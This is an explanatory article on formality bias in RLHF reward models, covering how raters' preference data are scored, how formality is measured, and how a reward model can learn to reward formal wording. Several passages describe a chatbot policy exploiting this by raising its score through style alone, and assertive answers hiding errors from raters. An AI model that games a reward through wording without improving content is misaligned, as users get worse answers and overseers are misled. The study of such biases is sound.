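# Formality bias in reward models: how raters' taste for formal wording is learned and exploited

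## What does a reward model learn from, and what makes an answer formal?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on human judgements, then use the scores to train the chatbot. Formality bias is a reward model's tendency to score an answer higher because its wording is formal, whatever its content. The bias matters because a chatbot trained on these scores can raise them by using more formal wording, without improving its answers.

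### From human choices to a trained language model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, which researchers call the policy, so that its answers score higher.

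The comparisons come from raters, who may be hired annotators, experts or ordinary users of a chatbot. A rater reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced each rating to a binary choice before training, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. The chosen answer need not be good, since two wrong answers still make a usable comparison. A binary choice also doesn't record the rater's reasons, so picking an answer for its accuracy leaves the same entry in the data as picking it for its polish.

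To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes none of these figures, so a score is meaningful only relative to another answer's score.

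The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. Training adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each comparison, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. The model can lower the loss by using any property of the text that helps separate chosen answers from rejected ones, including formality if the chosen answers happen to be more formal.

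In the last step, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Unchecked, this process tends to go too far, because the score is only a proxy for quality. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. A number called beta sets the penalty's strength, and a larger beta keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Developers can also use a reward model without further training through best-of-n sampling, in which they draw n answers from a language model and keep the one with the highest score.

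RLHF is partly meant to shape style. Lambert describes current practice as a sequence in which instruction tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, training on human preferences mostly shapes style, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning works on tasks with checkable answers. A reward model can therefore respond to wording without being defective, provided the wording it favors helps the person who asked. Lambert lists several known biases in preference data, including length, formatting, flattery and undue weight on an answer's opening words, but not formality. Outsiders have little data in which to look for a formality bias, because as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them.

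### Register and formality

In linguistics, register is the variety of language a writer uses for a situation, such as academic, neutral or chatty. Formality is where a text falls on the scale from casual to formal register. Pavlick and Tetreault (2016) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* that there is no agreed definition beyond that. Some researchers define formality by the social situation, such as the distance between writer and reader, while others mean little more than the absence of slang and bad grammar.

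Later work most often cites the account in Heylighen and Dewaele's *Formality of Language* (1999), in which an expression is formal when it is precise and keeps its meaning as the context changes. The sentence "I'll see him tomorrow" is clear only to someone who knows who is speaking, about whom and on what day. A formal version names both people and gives the date, so a stranger can still understand it. Heylighen and Dewaele call this deep formality and distinguish it from surface formality, in which the writer attends to form for the sake of convention or appearance. Their example of surface formality is a politician who adopts a formal style to seem precise and objective while hiding the details of a policy.

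They regard surface formality as a corruption of deep formality, and rarer. That may be right for human writers, who mostly have something to communicate, but it is less obviously right for a policy in training, which is rewarded for whatever wording scores well.

### Measuring formality

Heylighen and Dewaele also proposed a measure, the F-score (no relation to the accuracy statistic of the same name in machine learning). It rests on the idea that some classes of words lean on context more than others. A pronoun such as "it" needs something to point to, and a verb in the past tense points to a time. Nouns carry more of their meaning with them, and articles, adjectives and prepositions tend to travel with nouns. The formula adds the second group and subtracts the first:

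F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) / 2

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. The formula excludes conjunctions because their frequency showed no consistent relation to formality. In Dutch data, everyday speech scored about 39 to 44, novels 52.5, scientific texts 65.7 and newspapers 68.1.

Take a user who asks how to keep pasta from sticking. A casual answer might be:

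*Stir the pasta often while it cooks and it never sticks, so you do not need oil in the water.*

A formal answer with the same advice might be:

*Frequent stirring of the pasta during cooking prevents adhesion, and the addition of oil to the water is therefore unnecessary.*

Both versions have exactly 20 words, so each word counts for 5%.

| Word class | Casual version | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
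| Nouns | 15% | 35% |
| Adjectives | 0% | 10% |
| Prepositions | 5% | 20% |
| Articles | 10% | 15% |
| Pronouns | 15% | 0% |
| Verbs | 25% | 10% |
| Adverbs | 15% | 5% |
| Interjections | 0% | 0% |
| Conjunctions (outside the formula) | 15% | 5% |
| **F-score** | **37.5** | **82.5** |

The casual version scores (30 − 55 + 100) / 2 = 37.5, and the formal version scores (80 − 15 + 100) / 2 = 82.5. Most of the difference comes from turning verbs into nouns: "stir" becomes "stirring", "sticks" becomes "adhesion", and "need" becomes "the addition of".

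The 45-point gap overstates the difference in formality because the answers are so short. Heylighen and Dewaele warn that a sample needs a few hundred words before the F-score is even minimally reliable, and that scores for single sentences are only illustrative. Their English data lacked articles and interjections, so they used a reduced formula, on which telephone conversations scored 36 and informational writing 61. On the same formula, the pasta answers score 32.5 and 75, which fall outside that range at both ends. A two-sentence reply has too few words for the formula to work, though a long chatbot answer may have enough.

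The alternative is to ask people. Lahiri (2015), in *SQUINKY! A Corpus of Sentence-level Formality, Informativeness, and Implicature*, had online workers rate 7,032 sentences from blogs, news and forums on a scale from 1 to 7, with five ratings per sentence and almost no instructions. A second round with more experienced workers gave average ratings that correlated with the first at 0.68, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. For news sentences alone, the correlation was 0.35. Pavlick and Tetreault also found low agreement on news. On a measure of agreement that runs up to 1, their raters reached 0.83 for professional emails and 0.79 for posts on a question-and-answer site, but only 0.39 for news. People can easily tell that a contract is more formal than a text message, but they agree much less when comparing two tidy, edited sentences, and most chatbot answers are similarly tidy.

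Human ratings are slow to collect, so researchers also train classifiers and similar models to predict them. Briakou, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Olá, Bonjour, Salve! XFORMAL*, trained one on about 4,000 rated sentences and checked it against new human ratings of 200 sentences per language. The correlation was 0.81 in English, 0.71 in French, 0.70 in Italian and 0.64 in Brazilian Portuguese. In Rao and Tetreault's *Dear Sir or Madam, May I introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018), a study of rewriting informal English as formal English, an earlier automatic score correlated with human judgements at only 0.55 and 0.57 in two topic areas. A finding that a language model has become "more formal" therefore depends a good deal on how formality was measured.

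### What tends to come with formality

Formal answers often differ from casual ones in other ways too, and a rater may be responding to any of them. The most familiar difference is length, since formal texts tend to spell out more context, although the two pasta answers show that a formal answer doesn't have to be longer. Another is jargon, though a casual answer can also be technical, as in "the starch gelatinises, so just keep stirring it." The F-score doesn't measure jargon, so replacing "adhesion" with "sticking" in the formal answer leaves the score at 82.5.

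Both formal and casual answers can be confident or hedged. The casual cook is certain that the pasta "never sticks", while a formal writer could have written that stirring "may reduce adhesion". People are often both polite and formal with strangers, but "thanks so much for asking!" is polite and casual, and a court summons is formal without being especially polite. Lists and headings belong to layout rather than wording, but they can still distort measurements of formality because a bulleted list of noun phrases has few verbs and pronouns and will get a high F-score whether or not readers find it formal.

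Of the features that tend to accompany formality, standard dialect is the easiest to mistake for it, but the two can vary separately. Careful French negates with "ne" and "pas", while casual speakers drop the "ne". In a study of learners of French that Heylighen and Dewaele report, men dropped it more often than women, which made their speech less standard. Yet the men scored higher on formality in informal conversation (an F-score of 45 against 39). The pasta answer is casual but written in standard English.

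These accompanying features are hard to remove in practice. Pavlick and Tetreault asked people to make informal sentences from the question-and-answer site more formal, then sorted the changes in a sample of 100 rewrites. Half of the rewrites corrected capital letters, 39% changed punctuation, and 16% expanded contractions, which is close to a pure change of register. But 16% added information from the surrounding text, and 7% added politeness. If raters or reward models prefer the formal version of an answer, the experimenter has to check what else changed in the rewrite.

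### When formality is a spurious feature

A spurious feature is a property of an answer that predicts its score but, with everything else held fixed, does not make the answer better for its reader. Suppose a reward model scores the formal pasta answer one point above the casual one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that raters would choose the formal answer 73% of the time. The formality is spurious here because a cook learns the same two facts from either version, and the formal one takes more effort to read.

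Researchers call two such versions a counterfactual pair, meaning rewrites of one answer that differ in a single feature and as little else as possible. The difference between their scores is the reward gap. Even this pair differs in more than formality, because the casual answer tells the cook what to do while the formal one states a general fact about pasta, and some readers may care about that.

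Whether formal wording improves an answer depends on the request. A tenant who asks for a letter to a landlord about an unpaid deposit needs the names, the address, the sum and the dates, in wording that a judge who has met neither party could follow a year later. Heylighen and Dewaele expect formality to be highest in contracts, laws and treaties because accurate understanding is essential there. Much of the letter's formality is of the deep kind and helps the reader. A reward model that adds the same bonus for formal wording to every answer would rank the tenant's letters sensibly but the cooking tips badly, and an average over both kinds of request could hide the error.

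## Do human raters prefer formal answers, and is that a mistake?

A reward model can learn to favour formal answers from its raters only if the answers they choose tend to be more formal than the ones they reject. In some collections of human judgements the chosen answers are modestly more formal, while in others raters lean towards casual answers. These data record which answer people chose but not why, so deciding whether they made a mistake also takes evidence from psychology and some argument.

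### Why a hurried rater might go by the wording

Suppose a rater has to compare two answers about whether a tenant may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. The rater can judge the wording after reading a line or two, but has to know the law or look it up to judge the content. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue that raters look for ways to make the task easier, and so expect them to rely more on surface properties, such as fluency and complex language, than on factual accuracy, which takes effort to check. Their own raters had reason to hurry, because they earned £0.30 for each pair of answers they scored. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than a minute and a half per pair, even though some prompts contained a whole news article.

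Judging by the wording can even be sensible. Suppose one answer in every pair is right and the other wrong, and the right one is more formal in 65% of pairs. A rater who always picks the more formal answer is right 65% of the time and needs only a glance at each pair. A rater who looks everything up may be right 95% of the time but gets through far fewer pairs, and so earns less at a flat fee per pair. The shortcut fails in the 35% of pairs where the wrong answer is more formal.

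To see how raters read, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred 1,000 pairs of answers so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each pair. They skipped few words at the start of an answer and more towards the end, and they often made up their minds before finishing. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. A rater who stops halfway may have missed half the facts, but probably has a fair idea of how formal the answer is, since formality tends to stay the same throughout.

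That last step is an inference, because de Langis and colleagues did not measure formality. Skimming also did not clearly make the judgements less reliable. Agreement was low overall (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but raters who disagreed with each other had read about as much of the text as raters who agreed.

A rater's overall impression of an answer can also affect judgements that should be separate. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely than usual to contain false statements, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked them down for accuracy. Good wording might similarly make an answer seem more accurate, although this check did not vary the wording.

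### Do long words impress readers?

Many writers think readers prefer formal wording. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that a majority of undergraduates admit to deliberately using complex words to seem intelligent. In the first three experiments, Oppenheimer varied the complexity of texts to test whether this works, and readers judged the writers of more complex texts to be less intelligent. The texts included graduate school applications in which he had replaced complex words with shorter synonyms, according to The Daily Princetonian's *On erudite vernacular, i.e. big words* (2006).

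The students' belief has a parallel at work. In *Compensatory conspicuous communication*, Brown, Anicich and Galinsky (2020) found across nine studies that low status makes people use more jargon, and they propose that jargon helps make up for the missing status. Their result concerns what writers hope for rather than what readers think, and Oppenheimer's readers were not impressed.

Oppenheimer's findings don't establish that raters dislike formal answers. He studied needlessly complex vocabulary, which is only one part of formality, and his readers were also judging a person. Someone who reads a pompous application may suspect the applicant of showing off, but a rater comparing two chatbot answers isn't judging an applicant and may take the same words as a sign of expertise. We would need data on raters to know which reaction is more common.

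### How often do raters choose the more formal answer?

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a toolkit that addresses this directly. It starts from the pairs of answers in a preference dataset. An AI model, in most of their experiments Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then reads each pair and marks which answer "uses more formal language", or marks neither if the trait doesn't separate them. It does the same for 39 other traits, such as length, politeness and confidence. The toolkit compares these marks with the raters' choices and expresses the match as a number called strength:

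strength = relevance × (2 × agreement − 1)

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the AI model judged one answer more formal. Agreement is the share of those pairs in which the raters chose the more formal answer. The part in brackets is a version of Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when raters pick the more formal answer half the time, 1 when they always pick it and −1 when they never do. Multiplying by relevance keeps a trait that rarely comes up from looking important.

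Findeis and colleagues applied this to three datasets. PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial topics, with raters from varied backgrounds. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers that experts and non-experts both judged. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter their own prompts and vote between answers from two models. The agreement column below is calculated from the published kappa values.

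| Dataset | Pairs with one more formal answer | Raters chose it | Strength, "more formal" | Strength, "more casual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 59% | about 65% | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| MultiPref, all human raters | 37% | about 62% | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Chatbot Arena | 46% | about 53% | 0.03 | 0.02 |

In PRISM, formal language ranked second among the 40 traits, behind greater length (0.26) and just ahead of politeness (0.15). When one answer was more casual, PRISM raters chose it only about 35% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, formality made almost no difference.

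In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair of answers, so different kinds of rater can be compared. Findeis and colleagues split the experts' ratings into two sets, each covering every pair, and did the same with the non-experts' ratings.

| Trait of the answer | Experts, set 1 | Experts, set 2 | Non-experts, set 1 | Non-experts, set 2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
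| Uses more formal language | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Is more verbose | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The combined human figure for formality, 0.08, is lower than any of the four separate ones, so how the votes are combined also matters. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and the AI model even more, may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts do, which would fit the idea of a shortcut. But experts and non-experts differ on formality by at most 0.03, and their margins of error overlap or touch. The gap between the human raters and GPT-4-Turbo is clearer. The same ordering also appears for length and formatting, so it isn't specific to formality.

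All these numbers depend on how an AI model judges formality. Findeis and colleagues checked the AI model against their own labels for ten traits, but not for formality. When they switched to a different AI model and a sample of 1,000 MultiPref pairs, the strength for expert raters was 0.17 instead of about 0.10. In a comparison of released chatbots, one AI model rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more formal than GPT-4o (0.17), while another rated it as less formal (−0.26). The PRISM raters' preference for formality is large enough to take seriously, but the numbers are not precise to two decimal places.

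Length is a bigger problem because raters in all three datasets preferred longer answers, formal answers tend to be longer, and the strength measure doesn't separate the two. In MultiPref and on Chatbot Arena, raters slightly favored both the more formal and the more casual answers, which would be odd if they were choosing by register. This may be because a long answer has more room to show almost any trait, so some of the apparent taste for formality may be a taste for length.

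### What remains when length stays fixed?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, took length into account and did not decide in advance which traits to look for. They turned each answer in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to represent these differences with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. For each feature, a language model wrote a short description, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was especially strong. Another language model applied the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept only the features whose descriptions proved accurate.

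In the last step they estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices, using the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·z + c·d))

Here z is the value of the feature for the pair, positive if A is the answer with the feature, and d is the difference in word count between the two answers. The numbers a, b and c are fitted to the data. Because d has its own term, b shows how the feature relates to the choice among pairs with the same difference in length. To make b easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is how many percentage points more often an answer is likely to win when it has the feature and the other answer doesn't.

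They analyzed seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Several of the resulting features involve tone:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 points |
| PRISM | Neutral, informational tone without personal opinions | −8 points |
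| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety judgements) | Formal, impersonal, bureaucratic tone | +5 points |
| Reddit | Informal or colloquial language, or slang | +7 points |

The first row supports Feedback Forensics's finding that PRISM's raters like formal language, with length held fixed. But the feature combines a formal tone with the avoidance of partisan language, and that avoidance may matter more on subjects such as abortion and religion. The next row also suggests this, since a neutral tone lost votes when it came with a refusal to give opinions. Formality may be incidental to what these raters wanted. Movva and colleagues conclude that they wanted several viewpoints and a balanced treatment, but disliked answers that declined to take any position.

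The result for PKU-SafeRLHF is weaker. Only seven of that dataset's 16 features were statistically significant, and nine had larger effects than this one.

Movva and colleagues also compared datasets on the same features, using a language model to label 10,000 pairs from each. One feature was an informal, expressive tone, including jokes, exclamations and emojis. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favored it. In PRISM it made raters less likely to prefer an answer, and this was the largest effect of any feature in the comparison. Raters in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, also disliked informality and jokes.

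The two studies differ on Chatbot Arena, where Findeis and colleagues found almost no preference in either direction. Answer length may explain part of the difference, since only Movva and colleagues controlled for it. They also used more data from the site and left out coding and mathematics, where tone may matter less. An answer full of jokes and emojis is also much more informal than one that "uses more casual language", and it could win votes for being funny.

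The datasets also differ in much more than their raters' taste. PRISM's organizers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects, while visitors to Chatbot Arena ask about whatever they like. In the Reddit data, unpaid readers upvoted comments written by other people rather than a chatbot, on a forum where slang is normal. Because the subject, audience and source of the answers all change together, we can't tell from the contrast which of them leads raters to favor formality.

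Both studies show only correlation, as their authors acknowledge. Holding word count fixed rules out length as an explanation, but jargon, accuracy, politeness and formatting can still vary along with register. This uncertainty about cause matters a great deal for deciding whether the raters made a mistake. It matters less for predicting what a reward model will learn because, as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause the raters' choices.

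### Can wording hide errors?

Experiments from 2023 come closest to testing whether raters prefer formal wording, but they varied assertiveness and complexity rather than formality. Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. A hidden instruction told the model to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. In other runs, it told the model to use simple language, as if writing for a child, or long words and technical terms, as if it were an expert. One group of raters scored the overall quality of the answers, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex the answers were.

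Because the models wrote a new answer each time, the instructions could also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked a sample themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors according to paid raters | Errors according to Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
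| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Paid raters were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they reported fewer errors than the researchers did in every row, and less than a quarter as many in every row except the cautious one. The gap was widest for assertive answers, whose wording clearly misled the raters. These answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet the raters reported less than a third as many in them as in the cautious ones.

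Complex wording, which is closer to formality, did not have this effect. Raters found about as many errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers' own checks found fewer in the complex answers. On these tasks, a rater who took complex language as a sign of accuracy would have been right more often than not.

Oppenheimer's readers thought less of authors who used needlessly complex words, whereas raters in this experiment gave complex answers slightly higher quality scores. Oppenheimer changed the words of existing texts, but the language models wrote new answers, so the complex ones may also have been better in substance. That could partly explain the different results. Across all the answers, quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53), but Hosking and colleagues caution that the influence could run either way, since a good answer may seem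 more assertive.

They also offered early evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

Later work partly supports this. Findeis and colleagues found that raters tend to choose the more confident answer, with a strength of 0.10 on Chatbot Arena and in PRISM and 0.06 in MultiPref. With length fixed, Movva and colleagues found that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting lost 14 points in HH-RLHF, and that definitive answers gained 8 points on Reddit. In PRISM, however, answers asserting definitive opinions lost 8 points. Raters seem to like confidence when they want advice, but not when the subject is a moral or political dispute. Neither study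 repeated the comparison between the errors raters notice and the errors answers contain.

### When is a preference for formality a mistake?

Raters who choose the more formal answer may simply be following their instructions. Hosking and colleagues told raters to imagine they had sent the prompt and to say how happy they would be with each answer. People care how an answer sounds. Someone who asks a chatbot about abortion may want a measured tone, and may reasonably take slang as a sign that the answer isn't serious. On Chatbot Arena, the voters are the users, so if they prefer a breezy answer, it is hard to call that a mistake.

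This defense works when a rater likes formal language for its own sake, but not when the rater takes it as evidence that the content is accurate, because that inference can be wrong. One way to test for this is to show the rater which facts are wrong and ask again. A rater who now prefers the casual answer was using formality as a substitute for checking, and the first choice was a mistake by that rater's own standard. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that many choices of assertive answers would fail this test, but they don't establish the same for formal answers.

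Preference data seldom show whether raters chose an answer for its formal tone or for some other quality. Even de Langis and colleagues, who asked raters to explain every choice, offered only "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other" as reasons. None of these options would have recorded that a rater simply liked the tone.

Even if raters genuinely prefer formal answers, that preference may be the wrong one to learn from, since raters are often not the people who will use the chatbot. The 300 raters in the mouse-tracking study were all native speakers of English, 80% were white, and their average age was 39. Hosking and colleagues also hired only native speakers. Someone still learning English may find "frequent stirring prevents adhesion" harder to understand than these raters would.

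The best evidence that such differences matter concerns layout rather than formality. In Community Alignment, a dataset in which many raters judged enough answers for researchers to study each rater individually, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. The strength of the preference also varied with age, gender and education. If taste in register varies in a similar way, a single score for everyone will reflect the taste of most raters, which may differ from that of most users.

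Even a taste that raters and users share can cause trouble when a reward model applies it to other requests. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points in win rate, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. These answers lost because the prompts weren't about sustainability. One user wanted ideas for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and the losing answer suggested renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help with building a first website, and the losing answer brought up hosting companies that run on renewable energy. The raters were right to prefer answers that stuck to the question. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn that sustainability is bad in itself, and then mark down a good answer to someone who asks how to cut a household's carbon emissions.

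A preference for formality could go wrong in the same way. PRISM's raters may have had good reason to prefer a neutral, formal tone in discussions of religion, and Reddit's voters may be right that slang suits a forum thread, but neither preference suits both cooking tips and letters to a landlord. Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence the model in unexpected ways. This could happen even if every rater judged well, because the mistake would be to treat a judgement about one kind of request as a rule for all of them.

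## How does a reward model come to treat formality as a sign of quality?

A reward model can learn to favor formal wording in two ways. If raters tend to pick the more formal of two equally good answers, the model learns their taste from their choices. Raters who care only about quality can produce the same bias if formal answers are better on average. A model that can't judge quality reliably can then use formality to predict which answer the raters chose. These causes call for different remedies, and ordinary preference data can't show which one is responsible.

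### Rater bias

Take a set of pairs in which both answers are equally good and differ only in register, and suppose that raters choose the formal one with probability p. Let g be the reward gap, meaning the formal answer's score minus the casual one's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model's average loss on these pairs is

L(g) = −p · ln[1 / (1 + e^−g)] − (1 − p) · ln[1 / (1 + e^g)]

The slope of this curve equals the model's predicted probability minus p. Training therefore moves g until the prediction matches the raters' behavior:

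1 / (1 + e^−g) = p, and so g = ln(p / (1 − p))

Jargon, which often accompanies formality, can supply a realistic value of p. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in part of a widely used training set, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. That gives a gap of ln(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18. The figure is only an illustration, since the answers also differed in quality. With that gap, a casual answer needs content good enough to win 54.4% of the time against an equally formal answer just to score as well as a formal one.

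A reward model can learn the bias even if only some raters have it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case in which stress alters some raters' judgement. If 20% of comparisons come from people who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the overall rate at which that kind is chosen rises from 50% to 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. The numbers are hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to a taste for formal wording.

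Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this kind of bias. Random mistakes average out because they favor formal answers as often as casual ones, but a shared taste for formality consistently favors formal answers. With 100 comparisons, the statistical error on the reward gap between formal and casual answers is about 0.2, enough to hide a true gap of 0.18. With 10,000 comparisons, the error falls to 0.02, and the model can learn the bias quite precisely.

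Real answers to a prompt vary in quality as well as register, so even if most raters prefer formal answers, those answers may not score higher on average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study agreement with a user's mistaken beliefs, but their mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. They assume unlimited data and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model. Answers with the feature then score higher on average exactly when the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) is positive, where p is the probability that a rater prefers the answer with the feature and the average is taken over pairs in which only one answer has it.

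This average gives lopsided results a lot of weight. Suppose nine in ten formal answers beat the casual ones 60% of the time, while the tenth is so convoluted that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters choose the formal answer in 54% of comparisons, yet the average is −0.09, so the formal answers score slightly lower as a group. A win rate of 54.4% across mixed answers is therefore weaker evidence of a formality bonus than the simple formula suggests.

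### Unbiased raters and an imperfect model

Suppose that raters judge quality perfectly and don't care about formality. Across the answers, quality and formality each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The reward model can measure formality accurately from the words, but it has only a noisy signal of quality, equal to the true quality plus an independent error with variance v. The error might arise because the model can't tell whether a claim about tenancy law is right.

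The best linear estimate of quality has the form

estimated quality = a × signal + b × formality

The weights a and b are best when the remaining error is uncorrelated with both inputs, which gives two equations:

(1 + v)a + 0.5b = 1
0.5a + b = 0.5

Their solution is a = 0.75 / (0.75 + v) and b = 0.5v / (0.75 + v).

| Variance of the error (v) | Weight on the quality signal (a) | Weight on formality (b) |
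|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

When v is 1, formality gets two-thirds as much weight as the quality signal, although no rater considered formality. Developers fit a reward model to raters' choices rather than directly to quality, which changes the size of both weights. If all the variables follow a normal distribution, the ratio between the weights stays the same.

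Using formality makes the model more accurate when formality and quality are correlated as they were in training. With v at 1, it picks the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 75% if it used the quality signal alone. A developer who tested it on more pairs of the same kind would see this improvement. The model becomes less accurate when the correlation weakens or reverses. If the correlation falls to zero, the model is right 72% of the time, and if it reverses to −0.5, only 67%, while a model that ignored formality would stay at 75%. Rewriting an answer to be one standard deviation more formal, with no change in quality, would raise its expected score by 0.29.

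Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, offer a general theory of how such weights arise, and mention a preference for more formal answers as an example. They analyze direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same logistic loss but trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified linear model, the weight on a spurious feature is the difference between two terms, which they call mean spurious bias and correlation leakage. Mean spurious bias grows with how much more of the feature the chosen answers have than the rejected ones. Correlation leakage depends on how closely the feature is correlated with the features that matter.

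In the example with v at 1, these terms are 0.57 and 0.29, and their difference is the table's weight of 0.29, allowing for rounding. Moya and colleagues prove that the weight is nonzero except in special cases, and that more comparisons from the same source don't remove it. In one such case, the model measures quality without error, so both terms are 0.67 and cancel. Formal answers can therefore be better on average without producing a formality bonus, provided the raters are unbiased and the model measures quality perfectly.

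Their experiments suggest that real networks usually fall short of that. In one, they scrambled the relevant and irrelevant features together, so a small neural network had to learn to separate them. The blog post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* reports that accuracy was around 25% when they reversed the correlation at test time, whether they had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

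They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend hotels. Price, location and rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size were irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in the training data. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar data, 74% when the correlation was removed and 64% when it was reversed. With a correlation that strong, even a tiny error is enough to make the irrelevant feature outweigh the quality signal. The same two-input calculation with v at 0.05 gives them weights of 0.71 and 0.28. The link between formality and quality is probably much weaker in real preference data, so the hotel result shows that the mechanism works in a language model but not how large a formality bonus would be.

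A trained reward model can behave in the same way. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found that a reward model learned to reward a property that accompanied better answers, even though the judges did not favor the property itself.

The two causes respond differently to the changes a developer might make:

| Change | If the cause is rater bias | If the cause is noisy quality |
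|---|---|---|
| More comparisons of the same kind | The gap settles at ln(p / (1 − p)) | The weight stays, unless the extra data also help the model judge quality |
| A reward model that judges quality better | The gap stays | The weight shrinks toward zero |
| Raters with no taste for formality | The gap disappears | The weight stays |

### How a slight preference becomes a consistent ranking

A fitted gap of 0.18 matches the raters' preference, because it predicts the same 54.4% it was fitted to. Ranking answers by score exaggerates that preference, because a ranking ignores how close the scores are. If two answers have identical content, a reward model with this gap always ranks the formal one first, although raters would have chosen it only slightly more often than the casual one.

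The effect of a formality bonus depends on how much the answers differ in content. Suppose the difference in score due to content averages zero and has a standard deviation of one point. A bonus of 0.18 points then puts the formal answer ahead in 57% of pairs. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, the share rises to 96%. The bonus matters most when answers are nearly alike, as several drafts from the same language model often are.

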